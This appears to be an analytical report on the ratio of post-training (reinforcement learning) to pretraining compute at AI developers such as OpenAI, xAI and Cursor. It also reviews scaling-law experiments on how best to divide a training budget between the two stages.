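Roberts's talk supports the point about experiments. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final pretraining loss from much smaller runs, but Roberts said it had to work out again what scaling up meant for RL.

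OpenAI was also under commercial pressure. Anthropic's models had been consistently better at coding, and people had expected something called GPT-5 since late 2023. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models and saw this as a disaster. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, but Epoch AI doubts that this was decisive, because OpenAI could have trained a small model to imitate a large one.

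These are inferences about a company that has not explained its choice, but Kourabi and Patel's report supports them. They write that the GPT-5 series also used GPT-4o's base model, and that for 18 months all of the improvement in OpenAI's flagship models came from post-training. That would match Roberts's picture of the cake and cherry almost exactly. They do not name a source for the claim. They also describe OpenAI feeding data from its various training programmes back into mid-training, so the later models may have started from an updated version of GPT-4o's base rather than the original.

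Estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute are too uncertain to put a useful upper limit on GPT-5's post-training. Epoch AI's list of large models puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If GPT-5 started from a base model that took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, its post-training could have used up to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP before the total passed GPT-4.5's, for an r of about 0.7. However, in a later article, Epoch AI expects GPT-4.5 to have cost a little under $500 million. At $2 per H100-hour and 30% utilisation, that could buy about 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and r for GPT-5 could then be as high as 6. So even if GPT-5 used less total compute than GPT-4.5, its post-training could have used either less or more compute than its pretraining.

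Based on projections of OpenAI's finances, Epoch AI estimates that the company's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Experiments probably made GPT-5 more expensive to develop than GPT-4.5, even though its final training run was smaller.

Not every company shifted as far as OpenAI. Kourabi and Patel estimate that Google's post-training compute for Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably under 5% of pretraining at launch in 2025. They thought Google had increased it for Gemini 3 but was still behind its rivals. They estimate about 5% for Alibaba's Qwen team as of January 2026. They also say Google and Anthropic made significant gains from larger pretraining runs over the same period.

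### GPT-6 and the return to larger runs

In September 2025, Epoch AI predicted that training compute would rise again with GPT-6, well above GPT-5's level and probably above GPT-4.5's. It relied on the convergence argument that once post-training was a large part of the total, OpenAI could no longer scale it up without scaling up the whole run. Epoch AI added that shortages of pretraining text or RL environments might prevent the increase, and that the answer could depend on whether one counts the compute a larger model uses to write training data for a smaller one.

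OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark told a press briefing that Astra was the company's largest training run. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (吕, 2026) adds that OpenAI pretrained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate data centre in Texas, the first time it had used so many. If Clark's description is right, Epoch AI's prediction was correct.

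The number of chips allows a rough estimate of compute. Epoch AI assumed that a large OpenAI run in 2024 lasted 90 to 165 days. Over that time, 100,000 GPUs provide 216 to 396 million GPU-hours. At 30% utilisation, H100s would perform 2.3 to 4.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The newer Nvidia chips at Stargate's Texas site have about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed, which raises the range to roughly 0.6 to 1.1 × 10²⁷. Transformer calculates that GPT-5's pretraining would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to stay on the old GPT trend, and Astra may have reached that level a year later.

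Total compute may have risen as Epoch AI expected, but for a different reason. Epoch AI expected the rise because post-training could no longer grow cheaply, whereas Kourabi and Patel say that OpenAI had been having trouble with pretraining and had fixed it by January 2026. Clark's remarks fit their account well. Clark said that tests during pretraining showed a bigger jump from GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, to Astra than from earlier models to Sol. Those tests measure the base model before most of the RL, so they suggest that pretraining had again become a major source of improvement. New data centres would have encouraged larger runs in either case. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", which doesn't favour either explanation.

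Total training compute could also have reached a record while post-training's share fell. If GPT-5 used GPT-4o's base model and the estimate for Astra is about right, pretraining compute grew 15- to 28-fold from GPT-5 to Astra. OpenAI would have had to increase post-training compute by the same factor in 13 months to keep r constant.

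## Grok 4 and Cursor Composer: two claims that post-training reached pretraining scale

In May 2025, Roberts described OpenAI's hope of making reinforcement learning (RL) the larger part of training. Two months later, Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its new model, Grok 4, had already used as much compute for RL as for pretraining. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, later said it had used more compute to post-train its model Composer 1.5 than had been used to pretrain the base model.

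Neither company gave a unit for its claim. xAI probably meant chip time, in which case Grok 4's RL took perhaps half as many FLOP as pretraining, and possibly much less. Cursor's claim is easier to believe, because Cursor started from an open model that another developer had pretrained.

### What xAI claimed for Grok 4

xAI wrote in its launch announcement, *Grok 4* (2025), that it had used Colossus, its 200,000-GPU cluster, to run RL "at pretraining scale". The run used over ten times as much compute as before. "Pretraining scale" could mean that RL used as much compute as pretraining, or only that it ran on as many chips as a large pretraining run.

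The claim of parity comes from a slide in the launch livestream. The slide showed Grok 4's RL compute as large as its pretraining compute, and its pretraining compute as large as that of the previous model, Grok 3. According to the machine transcript in Metacast's *Elon Musk’s Gives AI Updates!!!* (2025), nobody said in the opening remarks that the two stages were equal. Musk said that training had grown tenfold from Grok 2 to Grok 3 and tenfold again to Grok 4, or a hundredfold in all. His colleague Tony Wu said the first increase went into pretraining and the second into reasoning and RL. xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, whose remarks R&D World also reported, said Grok 4 had ten times as much RL compute as any rival model.

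Musk's hundredfold increase doesn't fit the slide if it refers to total training compute. If Grok 2's pretraining used 1 unit of compute, Grok 3's used 10, and Grok 4 used 10 for pretraining and 10 for RL. Grok 4's total is then 20 times Grok 2's and about twice Grok 3's. Musk seems to have multiplied a tenfold rise in pretraining by a tenfold rise in RL. The slide is consistent with a tenfold rise in RL if r for Grok 3 was about 0.1, which is not far above the 0.055 for R1 calculated from DeepSeek's GPU-hours.

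Ba's comparison with rivals is harder to assess, because OpenAI had not published the RL compute for o3. Ba also spoke of putting all 200,000 GPUs into RL, but Musk said on the same livestream that xAI was still training its next foundation model. Unless that training ran on other chips, xAI did not use the whole cluster for RL the entire time.

Some press accounts changed the claim. TBPN Digest (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, reported equal spending on pretraining and post-training, although xAI had given no dollar figures. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* applied the tenfold increase to all of Grok 4's training, as Musk had, and noted that xAI had not published a model card or a description of how it built the model. The Information stayed closest to the announcement, reporting ten times as much compute on RL for Grok 4 as for Grok 3.

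### Equal chip time, unequal arithmetic

xAI had enough chips to reach parity in GPU-hours. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million. If half of those hours went to RL, the full cluster could have supplied them in 26 days, and xAI released Grok 4 nearly five months after Grok 3. Parity in FLOP would have been much harder if RL used the chips only a fifth as fully as pretraining. It would then have needed five times as many hours, or 128 days of the entire cluster.

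The estimate of one fifth comes from token prices. Grok 4 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Reading and writing a token take about the same amount of arithmetic, but reading uses chips much as pretraining does, while writing uses them as RL rollouts do. If prices reflect chip time, a chip takes five times as long to write a token as to read one, so it does arithmetic a fifth as fast when writing. With equal GPU-hours for the two stages, r in FLOP would be 0.2, and post-training's share would be 17% rather than 50%.

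This is weak evidence, because companies also set prices for commercial reasons. *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026), from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), lists prices with the same one-to-five ratio for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5.1, but a one-to-three ratio for Grok 4.7. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) lists prices with a one-to-six ratio for another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

Cursor's prices are a further reason for doubt. Its *Composer* product page lists Composer 2.5 at $0.50 for input and $2.50 for output, or $3 and $15 in a faster mode. Generating text faster should mainly raise the cost of output, because the chip serves fewer users at once. Yet both prices rise sixfold, which suggests that the one-to-five ratio between input and output prices is partly a pricing convention.

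RL can also keep chips busier than a public service can, because no user is waiting for a reply and the developer can generate more answers at once. But RL loses time waiting for the longest rollouts to finish.

Even if the prices are a perfect guide, the one-fifth figure applies only to generation, which accounts for 2N of the 8N FLOP per rollout token. If learning runs as efficiently as pretraining, and pretraining takes one unit of time per N FLOP, then generation takes 2 × 5 = 10 units and learning takes 6. The total is 16 units, whereas pretraining would take 8 for the same FLOP. RL as a whole therefore runs at half of pretraining's utilisation, and equal GPU-hours mean r = 0.5.

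The value of r gets closer to 0.2 as generation takes up more of the FLOP, for example because the developer discards many rollouts. If generation took up 89% of the FLOP, as in *Divergent Paths*, r would be 0.22.

Denain and Wu's estimates of utilisation in RL and pretraining allow a check that does not depend on prices. At the midpoint of each range on a logarithmic scale, RL's utilisation is 0.44 times pretraining's using the figures in their main text, and 0.14 times using those in their appendix. The table shows what equal GPU-hours would mean for compute under each ratio.

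| Assumption about RL's use of chips | r in FLOP | Post-training share |
|---|---|---|
| Generation at one fifth of pretraining's utilisation, learning at the same utilisation, no discarded rollouts | 0.5 | 33% |
| Denain and Wu, main text | 0.44 | 30% |
| All of RL at one fifth | 0.2 | 17% |
| Denain and Wu, appendix | 0.14 | 12% |
| As in DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 0.05–0.1 | 5–9% |

R1-Zero is probably too pessimistic a guide. xAI reported that new infrastructure and algorithms had made its training six times as compute-efficient. It did not explain whether the gain came from the chips doing more arithmetic per hour or from the model learning more from each operation. If the whole gain came from the chips doing more arithmetic per hour, a tenfold increase in RL arithmetic would have needed only 1.7 times as many chip-hours.

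Epoch AI's estimates of Grok 4's total compute can't settle whether post-training matched pretraining. Epoch AI estimates about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 246 million H100-hours, which implies average utilisation of 56% of the chip's 16-bit peak. That is above the range Epoch AI considers typical for large runs, even before allowing for RL. If the training used 8-bit arithmetic, utilisation would be 28% of the chip's higher 8-bit peak. Both estimates rest largely on public statements by xAI that Epoch AI describes as "often vague".

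GPU-time is still the more likely reading of the slide, because xAI described its RL run by the cluster it used and could easily have matched pretraining in GPU-time. If so, an estimate based on pretraining alone should be raised by roughly 10% to 50%, not doubled. But the slide may have been as schematic as Roberts's diagram, in which case even parity in GPU-time is uncertain.

### How Cursor could pass parity cheaply

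Cursor made its claim in a short announcement, *Introducing Composer 1.5*. The model came out between Composer 1, which was available by October 2025, and Composer 2, which followed in March 2026. Cursor had scaled up RL by a factor of 20 on the same pretrained model it used for Composer 1. It wrote that post-training compute "even surpasses" the compute used to pretrain the base model.

The announcement does not name that base model. If Composer 1.5's post-training compute only just exceeded its base model's pretraining compute, and nearly all of that post-training was RL, r for Composer 1 would be about 0.05, close to the value for R1, whose developer had pretrained its own base model.

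Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* describes how Cursor applied mid-training and RL to an open-source model to get something useful to customers quickly, then specialised it for work inside its own product. Cursor was therefore comparing its post-training compute with another company's pretraining compute, and choosing a smaller base model lowers the amount of post-training needed to match it.

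Composer 2's base model allows a rough calculation of the cost. It is Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese developer Moonshot with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Assume that Moonshot pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens in all, close to the 33 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro:

6 × 32 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

At 30% utilisation, that takes about 5.3 million H100-hours, or $11 million at $2 an hour. A company could therefore reach parity in GPU-hours by spending about the same amount on RL. Parity in FLOP would cost about $53 million if RL ran at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation. Half of Epoch AI's cost estimate for Grok 4 is $245 million. That company and xAI could both truthfully report r = 1 in GPU-hours, although xAI would have spent more than 20 times as much on RL.

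Llama-Nemotron Ultra is the opposite case, since its very large base model kept r low.

### Composer 2 and the 85% figure

Moonshot publicly confirmed reports that Cursor had used its model for Composer 2. In the statement, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot credits Cursor with continued pretraining and "high-compute RL training". Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes both in detail but doesn't give a compute total.

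Cursor first continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a mixture of mostly code, then trained it on longer documents and did a short round of supervised fine-tuning. It then trained the model with RL on software tasks in simulated Cursor sessions. The model improved from 36.0% to 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark. On the public benchmark SWE-bench Multilingual, it scored 73.7%, barely above the 73.0% Moonshot reported for the base model. Much of the extra compute thus went into making the model better at Cursor's kind of work.

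Cursor's set-up should have wasted less chip time than R1-Zero's, because generation and learning ran at the same time on separate machines. But its compute is harder to add up, because Cursor ran the learning step itself while another company, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe. Counting only the chips in Cursor's training cluster would leave out the compute used for rollouts.

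A total in FLOP is also hard to interpret, because Cursor used 4-bit arithmetic for part of each learning step and 8-bit for another part. Chips can do more 4-bit than 8-bit operations in an hour, so the same number of FLOP can take different amounts of time.

Composer 2.5, also from 2026, is the first of these models with a published percentage. According to Cursor, 85% of the model's total compute went into "additional training and RL", and Moonshot used the other 15% to train Kimi K2 and its successor K2.5. Build Fast with AI reads Cursor's chart as giving 7.5% to each. A share of 85% means r = 5.7, well above parity. The Decoder described the 85% as a share of the compute budget, but it is a share of all the compute used to train the model, including Moonshot's, and not of Cursor's budget alone.

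The 85% includes more than RL. Cursor confirmed in a forum post that Composer 2.5 also had continued pretraining, which could count as either pretraining or post-training. If continued pretraining made up 10% of the total, counting it as pretraining would give r = 75 ÷ 25 = 3. For r to fall to 1, continued pretraining would have to make up 35% of the total, more than twice what Moonshot had used to pretrain the model. So the claim of parity probably holds under any reasonable boundary between the two.

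Cursor doesn't give a unit for the 85% either, but FLOP is more plausible here than for Grok 4. An outsider can estimate a base model's FLOP from its active parameters and number of training tokens, but needs the developer's records to know its GPU-hours. GPU-hours on different chips also aren't a good comparison of compute, and Cursor did its continued pretraining for Composer 2 on Nvidia's recent B300s.

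If the 85% refers to GPU-hours and all of Cursor's training ran at a fifth of Moonshot's utilisation on equivalent chips, r in FLOP would be about 1.1. It would fall to 0.6 if continued pretraining made up 10% of the hours, ran as efficiently as Moonshot's training and counted as pretraining, while the rest still ran at that lower utilisation. Composer 2.5 therefore falls below parity only if several unfavourable assumptions hold at once.

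Cursor also trains Composer on its customers' sessions. It describes deploying new versions of the model, using customers' responses as a reward signal, and releasing an improved version several times a day. The rollouts in this kind of RL are work Cursor would have done for customers anyway, so it could count the compute for generating them as either post-training or ordinary service. Because training continues after release, r rises over time for what customers see as the same product.

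### Larger models from SpaceXAI and Cursor

Cursor, whose product is now called Grok Build, announced that it was training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. If the rough figure for Kimi K2.5 is right and the 85% refers to FLOP, Composer 2.5 took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ total FLOP. Ten times that is a little less than Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Keeping an 85% share at that scale would take about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of post-training, and the two companies would also have to supply the compute for pretraining.

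Grok 4.5, released in July 2026, may be that model. Cursor trained it jointly with SpaceXAI on a broader data mixture than Composer's, including trillions of tokens from Cursor. SpaceXAI reported using tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips and scaling up RL, but gave no ratio comparable to the 85% in its description of the training.

Grok 4.6 followed in August. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) describes a longer "supplemental" training run than Grok 4.5 had received, followed by supervised fine-tuning and RL. The supplemental run used some model-written text, and Grok 4.5 generated the fine-tuning examples. The ratio of post-training to pretraining compute for Grok 4.6 would depend on whether the supplemental run counts as pretraining, and on whether the compute used to generate the text and examples counts at all.

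For Grok 4.7, in September, SpaceXAI used a new, larger base model and a longer RL run on harder tasks, many of which take hours to complete. Compute probably rose in both pretraining and post-training, so r could have gone up or down.

In November, Musk said that Grok 4.8 had finished pretraining and entered RL. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI had rewritten its RL and inference software in C and C++, which had delayed the model. If the new software keeps chips busier, the company could do more RL arithmetic in the same number of GPU-hours, which would raise its r in FLOP even if its r in GPU-hours stayed the same.

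### Questions to ask of a parity claim

1. Which unit did the developer use? Parity in GPU-hours can mean an r in FLOP of 0.5 or less. A dollar figure may also include payments for tasks and human expertise.

2. Which base model is in the comparison, and who trained it? The absolute amount of pretraining compute matters more than the ratio for judging whether post-training has reached frontier scale. It also shows whether the developer could raise r by choosing a smaller base. (The legal duties of a company that modifies another's model are a separate matter.)

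3. Which stages count as post-training? Continued pretraining is the most obvious doubtful case, but specialist models and text from a teacher model can matter as much, as R1-Zero did for R1.

4. Does the figure include experiments? xAI and Cursor have not said. If xAI's experiments followed the same pattern as Olmo 3's, parity in Grok 4's final training run would mean about four times as many GPU-hours on RL as on pretraining over the whole project. The increase in FLOP could be smaller, because Denain and Wu note that experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

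## Experiments on dividing a budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning

The ratios that developers report don't show whether they divided their compute well. To find the best division, researchers have to train many models with the same total compute, varying the split between pretraining and reinforcement learning (RL). That would be far too expensive at frontier scale, so the evidence comes from small models and from experiments on RL alone.

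For small models that play chess, Shen and colleagues calculated that RL's best share of total compute rose from about 20% at 50 million parameters to about 28% at 680 million. These percentages are a poor guide to frontier models. But in larger experiments on RL alone, the gains from more RL on a fixed set of tasks level off at a ceiling, which a better base model seems to raise.

### Training chess models through both stages

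Chess lets researchers study the whole training pipeline with little compute. Game records are plentiful, a program can check every move, and even small models can learn to play. Shen and colleagues wrote each move as four tokens: the piece, the square it left, the square it reached, and a marker for special events such as check. The vocabulary has 81 tokens, compared with about 100,000 for the language model they used in a later test.

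In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion parameters, learned to predict the next token in human games from the website Lichess. The longest runs used about 52 billion tokens. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then taught the models to reason in chess moves, using 33,000 puzzles for which a pretrained model had played out several possible continuations. The models learned to list continuations like these and then choose the best one. In RL, they made eight attempts at each puzzle, and an attempt scored 1 if every move matched the solution and 0 otherwise.

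The RL experiments started from 36 pretrained models in four sizes: 20, 50, 200 and 680 million parameters. Each model went through the same supervised fine-tuning and then 1,000 to 5,000 steps of RL. This let the researchers compare long pretraining plus a little RL with short pretraining plus a lot of RL at the same total compute budget. On small budgets, longer pretraining worked better because extra RL could not make up for a weak base model. As the budget grew, the best runs used a larger share of compute for RL. For the 20-million-parameter model, that share rose from 5% to 32%.

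That result is for pass@1, the chance of solving a puzzle on one attempt. On pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, RL barely helped the larger models and sometimes made them slightly worse, and more pretraining was often the better use of compute. The best split therefore depends on whether the developer wants a model that is usually right on the first attempt or one that can find the answer at least once in many attempts.

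The order of training may have contributed to the weak pass@16 results, since all the chess models had SFT before RL. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, applied RL to a 1-billion-parameter language model at many points in its pretraining. Pass@32 on school maths problems fell when RL followed SFT, but rose when they applied RL directly to the base model. The effect of RL also depends on the task. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found that RL on maths tended to lower a model's chance of solving a maths problem within 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task the base model rarely solved, the same training raised that chance from 34% to 51%.

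### A formula for both stages

From these runs, Shen and colleagues fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from the resources used in training:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref).

R is the pass@1 score on puzzles of medium difficulty, L is the pretraining loss, and C_RL is the compute spent on RL. N and T are again the numbers of parameters and pretraining tokens. C_ref is a reference amount of compute, which the researchers set at 10²⁰ FLOP.

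The first term, f(L), is the score a model would reach after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL. It depends only on the pretraining loss:

f(L) = 0.031 + 129.85 × e^(−12.85 L).

The second term adjusts for the RL compute used. Its slope, g, is how much each tenfold increase in RL compute adds to the score. Most of the runs used less than 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, which makes the bracket negative, so the formula subtracts from f. The slope is the sum of a constant, a multiple of log T and a multiple of log N, with about twice as much weight on tokens as on parameters.

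Pretraining thus raises the score at a given amount of RL and makes later RL more productive. Ranking the models by pretraining loss gives almost exactly their ranking after 10²⁰ FLOP of RL, with a correlation of 0.99. The slope of improvement with further RL is harder to predict, and its correlation with the logarithm of pretraining tokens is 0.84.

To score a model that nobody has trained, the formula also needs a prediction of its pretraining loss. For this the researchers used a standard form, fitted to their own chess runs:

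L = 0.412 + a/N^0.40 + b/T^0.68,

where a and b are constants. However large the model and however much it reads, its loss can't fall below 0.412.

### How the best split follows

With a total budget C and a model of size N, choosing the number of pretraining tokens settles everything else. Pretraining takes 6NT, SFT takes a fixed amount, and RL gets what is left:

C_RL = C − 6NT − C_SFT.

Shen and colleagues tried about 400 such splits for each of 260 budgets, between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOP, and for 13 model sizes from 20 million to 2 billion parameters. At each budget they kept the split and model size with the highest predicted score. The best model size increased with the budget. RL's share was about 20% (r = 0.25) when the 50-million-parameter model became the best choice, and about 28% (r = 0.39) when the 680-million-parameter model did. These figures exclude SFT, so post-training's total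 share would be slightly higher.

The rise occurs because both stages have diminishing returns, but pretraining's diminish faster. Each doubling of RL compute adds the same amount to the predicted score, while each doubling of pretraining tokens adds less than the last because the loss is approaching its floor. At that floor, a loss of 0.412, f is about 0.68 and more pretraining cannot raise it.

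Some of this comes from the choice of formula, which caps f but not the benefit of RL and so favours RL at large budgets. But RL's share was already rising in the 20-million-parameter runs before anyone had fitted a formula, so the trend within the tested range is probably real.

### How firm the percentages are

The predicted score is nearly flat around the best split, so Shen and colleagues looked at all splits within 0.001 of the best score and all those within 0.005. Each group covers a range of RL shares, and both ranges move upward as compute grows. This supports the rising trend more than any exact percentage. Changing the reference compute between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ FLOP moves the best RL share by only a few percentage points.

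The researchers also tested the formula by leaving out one run at a time, refitting the formula and predicting the missing run's score. The typical error was 0.019, which fell to 0.010 when they used the run's measured pretraining loss instead of a predicted one. In a harder test, they left out all runs of one model size. The error was 0.013 to 0.017 for the three smaller sizes but 0.048 for the 680-million-parameter model, the only one larger than any model used to fit the formula.

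An error of 0.048 is almost ten times the wider tolerance of 0.005 the researchers used for the best split. This comparison is a little unfair, because an error that affects every split of a model equally doesn't change which split is best. But the tests checked predicted scores, not predicted splits, so the accuracy of the 28% figure remains largely uncertain.

### Why the law does not reach the frontier

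Extrapolating from these results gives only a very rough estimate of the model size at which RL's share would reach 50%. The share rises by eight percentage points between 50 and 680 million parameters. A straight line through those two results, with model size on a logarithmic scale, reaches 50% at about 900 billion parameters, close to the total size of some current models. If each share could be off by up to two points in either direction, the line could reach 50% anywhere between about 50 billion and 4 quadrillion parameters.

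The formula would also give impossible results at large enough RL budgets. It adds the same amount to the percentage of puzzles solved for every tenfold increase in RL compute, so it would eventually exceed 100%. Shen and colleagues describe it as a local approximation to a curve that levels off. Their largest simulated budget was 10²¹ FLOP, and frontier training runs now use at least 100,000 times as much.

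Chess is also unusual in ways that affect the split. The rewards are exact, and the model doesn't need to know about the world or write well. Pretraining loss falls much faster with extra data than it does for language (an exponent of 0.68 rather than about 0.28). The point at which RL becomes the better use of compute would almost certainly be different for a language model.

Shen and colleagues also ran one test on language. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on mostly mathematical text, saved 14 versions between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens, and gave each the same SFT and RL. Versions with lower pretraining loss again scored higher after RL and improved faster. This suggests that the two benefits of pretraining aren't specific to chess. But the test used a single model size, and the researchers didn't use it to calculate the best split between pretraining and RL.

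The ratio of RL to pretraining compute, r, also depends on the unit here, because a FLOP of RL usually takes more chip time than a FLOP of pretraining. In the chess formula, the score depends on the logarithm of RL compute, so the extra chip time lowers the achievable score but leaves the best share of the budget for RL roughly unchanged. If 28% of the GPU-hours went to RL, at a fifth of pretraining's utilisation, r would be 0.39 in GPU-hours but about 0.08 in FLOP.

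The chess results therefore can't show that DeepSeek's 10% for V3.2 was too low, or that Cursor's 85% for Composer 2.5 was too high.

### An S-shaped curve for RL

Khatri and colleagues studied RL at a much larger scale, but kept the base model fixed within each experiment. They found that the score follows an S-shaped curve as RL compute grows:

R_C = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R_C is the model's score after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is its score before RL. A is the ceiling, the score the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, so a smaller C_mid means faster progress. B sets how steeply the score climbs around that midpoint.

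Khatri and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours, so B and C_mid depend on engineering as well as learning. When they reorganised training to reduce the time chips spent idle, B improved substantially while the ceiling hardly changed.

Their longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek used about as many hours for R1-Zero, on older chips and for a model with about five times as many active parameters. The training problems came from a set of 53,000 math problems. The researchers held back 1,000 of these and, every 100 steps, measured how often the model solved them.

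They fitted the curve to the first half of the run, excluding the first 1,500 hours, when progress doesn't yet follow the S shape. The fit gave a ceiling (A) of 0.645 and B = 1.70, and the second half of the run stayed close to the predicted curve. Fitting the whole run gave a ceiling of 0.655. Three repeats of a smaller run suggested a margin of error of about 0.02 in the ceiling, so the two estimates agree within that margin.

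The predicted ceiling depended heavily on the type of curve. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, predicted a ceiling of 1.0 from the same early data, meaning the model would eventually solve every problem. When the researchers left out the first 5,000 hours instead of the first 1,500, the power law's prediction fell to 0.74, while the S-curve still gave 0.645.

This is good evidence that developers can forecast an RL run that is already going well, but weaker evidence that they can forecast a much larger one. Going from 50,000 to 100,000 hours only doubles the compute, whereas OpenAI increased it tenfold between o1 and o3. In a second test, on a mixture-of-experts model, the forecast covered less than a threefold increase. Cheng and colleagues later found that the reliability of such forecasts varies with the training mixture and the kind of task.

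### More compute on the same tasks

The formula shows how quickly a fixed RL set-up runs out of improvement. With B = 1.70, progress towards the ceiling looks like this:

| RL compute, as a multiple of C_mid | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 76% |
| 4 | 91% |
| 10 | 98% |
| 100 | 99.96% |

The first tenfold increase in compute beyond C_mid delivers 48% of the possible gain, and the next delivers 2%. A straight line drawn at the midpoint, like those in the chess formula, would predict 98% from the first increase, about twice the true figure. A developer could therefore match pretraining compute by running RL on the same tasks for longer, but much of that compute might produce almost no further gain.

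This is partly because the model can learn from fewer and fewer of the problems as training continues. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more RL compute meant more passes through the same problems. Their recipe skips problems on which every attempt gets the same score, and permanently drops any problem the model has solved at least 90% of the time.

The ceiling depends on the whole training set-up, though, and developers can raise it. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to a higher ceiling. Larger batches had a similar effect. Before the researchers settled on their final recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling (A) from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger model had a much higher ceiling and outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth as much RL compute.

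New training problems might also raise the ceiling. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) lists training data and grader quality among the factors that can change it, and treats the choice of loss function as mainly affecting efficiency. Khatri and colleagues found that the loss function could change the ceiling too, at least in their early experiments. They left the effects of more RL data and more pretraining to later work.

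In the chess experiments, the RL runs for the 20-million-parameter model were long enough for Shen and colleagues to estimate performance ceilings. Across ten versions with different amounts of pretraining, the ceiling ranged from 0.12 to 0.47, and pretraining loss explained 90% of the variation. A model near the bottom of that range couldn't catch up through RL alone, at least with that recipe and those puzzles. If the same holds for language models, a developer that keeps increasing r on an old base model will eventually gain more from pretraining a new one.

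### Larger models learn more from RL

Larger base models also seem to get more from each unit of RL compute. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, ran RL on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 maths problems. They measured the error rate, E, which is the fraction of test problems the model fails to solve, and found that it fell as a power of RL compute:

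log E = −k(N) × log C + constant.

The constant differs from one model to another. The exponent k measures how fast a model of size N learns, and it grows with size up to a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N).

Tan and colleagues estimated that, for the base models, K_max is 0.135 and N₀, the model size at which k reaches half its limit, is 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what these values imply.

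| Parameters | k | Errors removed by ten times as much RL compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.005 | 1% |
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 27% |

Most of the advantage of size appears by 32 billion parameters. At equal compute, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion one at first, because each training step takes less compute on a smaller model and the same budget therefore allows more steps. This law doesn't include a limit on performance either, but in an appendix Tan and colleagues describe an S-shaped alternative with a minimum error rate, which also fits their data well.

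This finding could support either a lower or a higher r. A larger base model needs less RL to reach a given score, so r can be lower if the developer is aiming for a particular score. But each extra unit of RL also improves a large base model more than a small one, which gives a developer who has already trained a large model a reason to raise r. Tan and colleagues counted only the compute for RL, so their results can't show which consideration matters more.

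Pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model takes 2.25 times as much compute as pretraining a 32-billion-parameter model on the same text. A tenfold increase in RL compute then removes 23% of the larger model's errors, compared with 20% of the smaller model's. These results suggest that, at this size, a larger base model is worth the extra pretraining compute mainly if it performs better before RL or can reach a higher maximum performance with it.

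Some of the benefit attributed to model size may also come from better pretraining. In the chess experiments, the number of pretraining tokens affected the RL slope more than model size did. Bansal and colleagues compared models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, both pretrained on the same 50 billion tokens. The larger model scored higher before and after RL but did not gain more from it. Adding 10 billion tokens rich in mathematics to the smaller model's pretraining substantially increased its gain from RL. Tan and colleagues' own results for Meta's Llama 3 also suggest that pretraining matters. The same formula fits, but a tenfold increase in RL compute removes at most 19% of errors, compared with 26% for the equivalent Qwen models.

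These results all measure performance on the kind of problem the models were trained on with RL. When Tan and colleagues tested other subjects, RL on mathematics brought little improvement in coding or science, and some larger models became worse at logic puzzles. Pretraining improves a model across many subjects. A split chosen to maximise one maths or chess score will therefore probably give RL too much compute for a general-purpose model, unless the RL covers many subjects too.

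### When to start RL and how to spend its budget

A developer could also change the split by stopping pretraining early. Bansal and colleagues found that RL began to work after only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, when it raised their model's pass@1 on school maths problems from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone matched SFT followed by RL. Some runs that started between those two points did not improve at all. The researchers continued every run until it stopped improving, however much compute that took. Their results show that RL can start early, but the chess experiments, which limited total compute, suggest that starting very early is wasteful.

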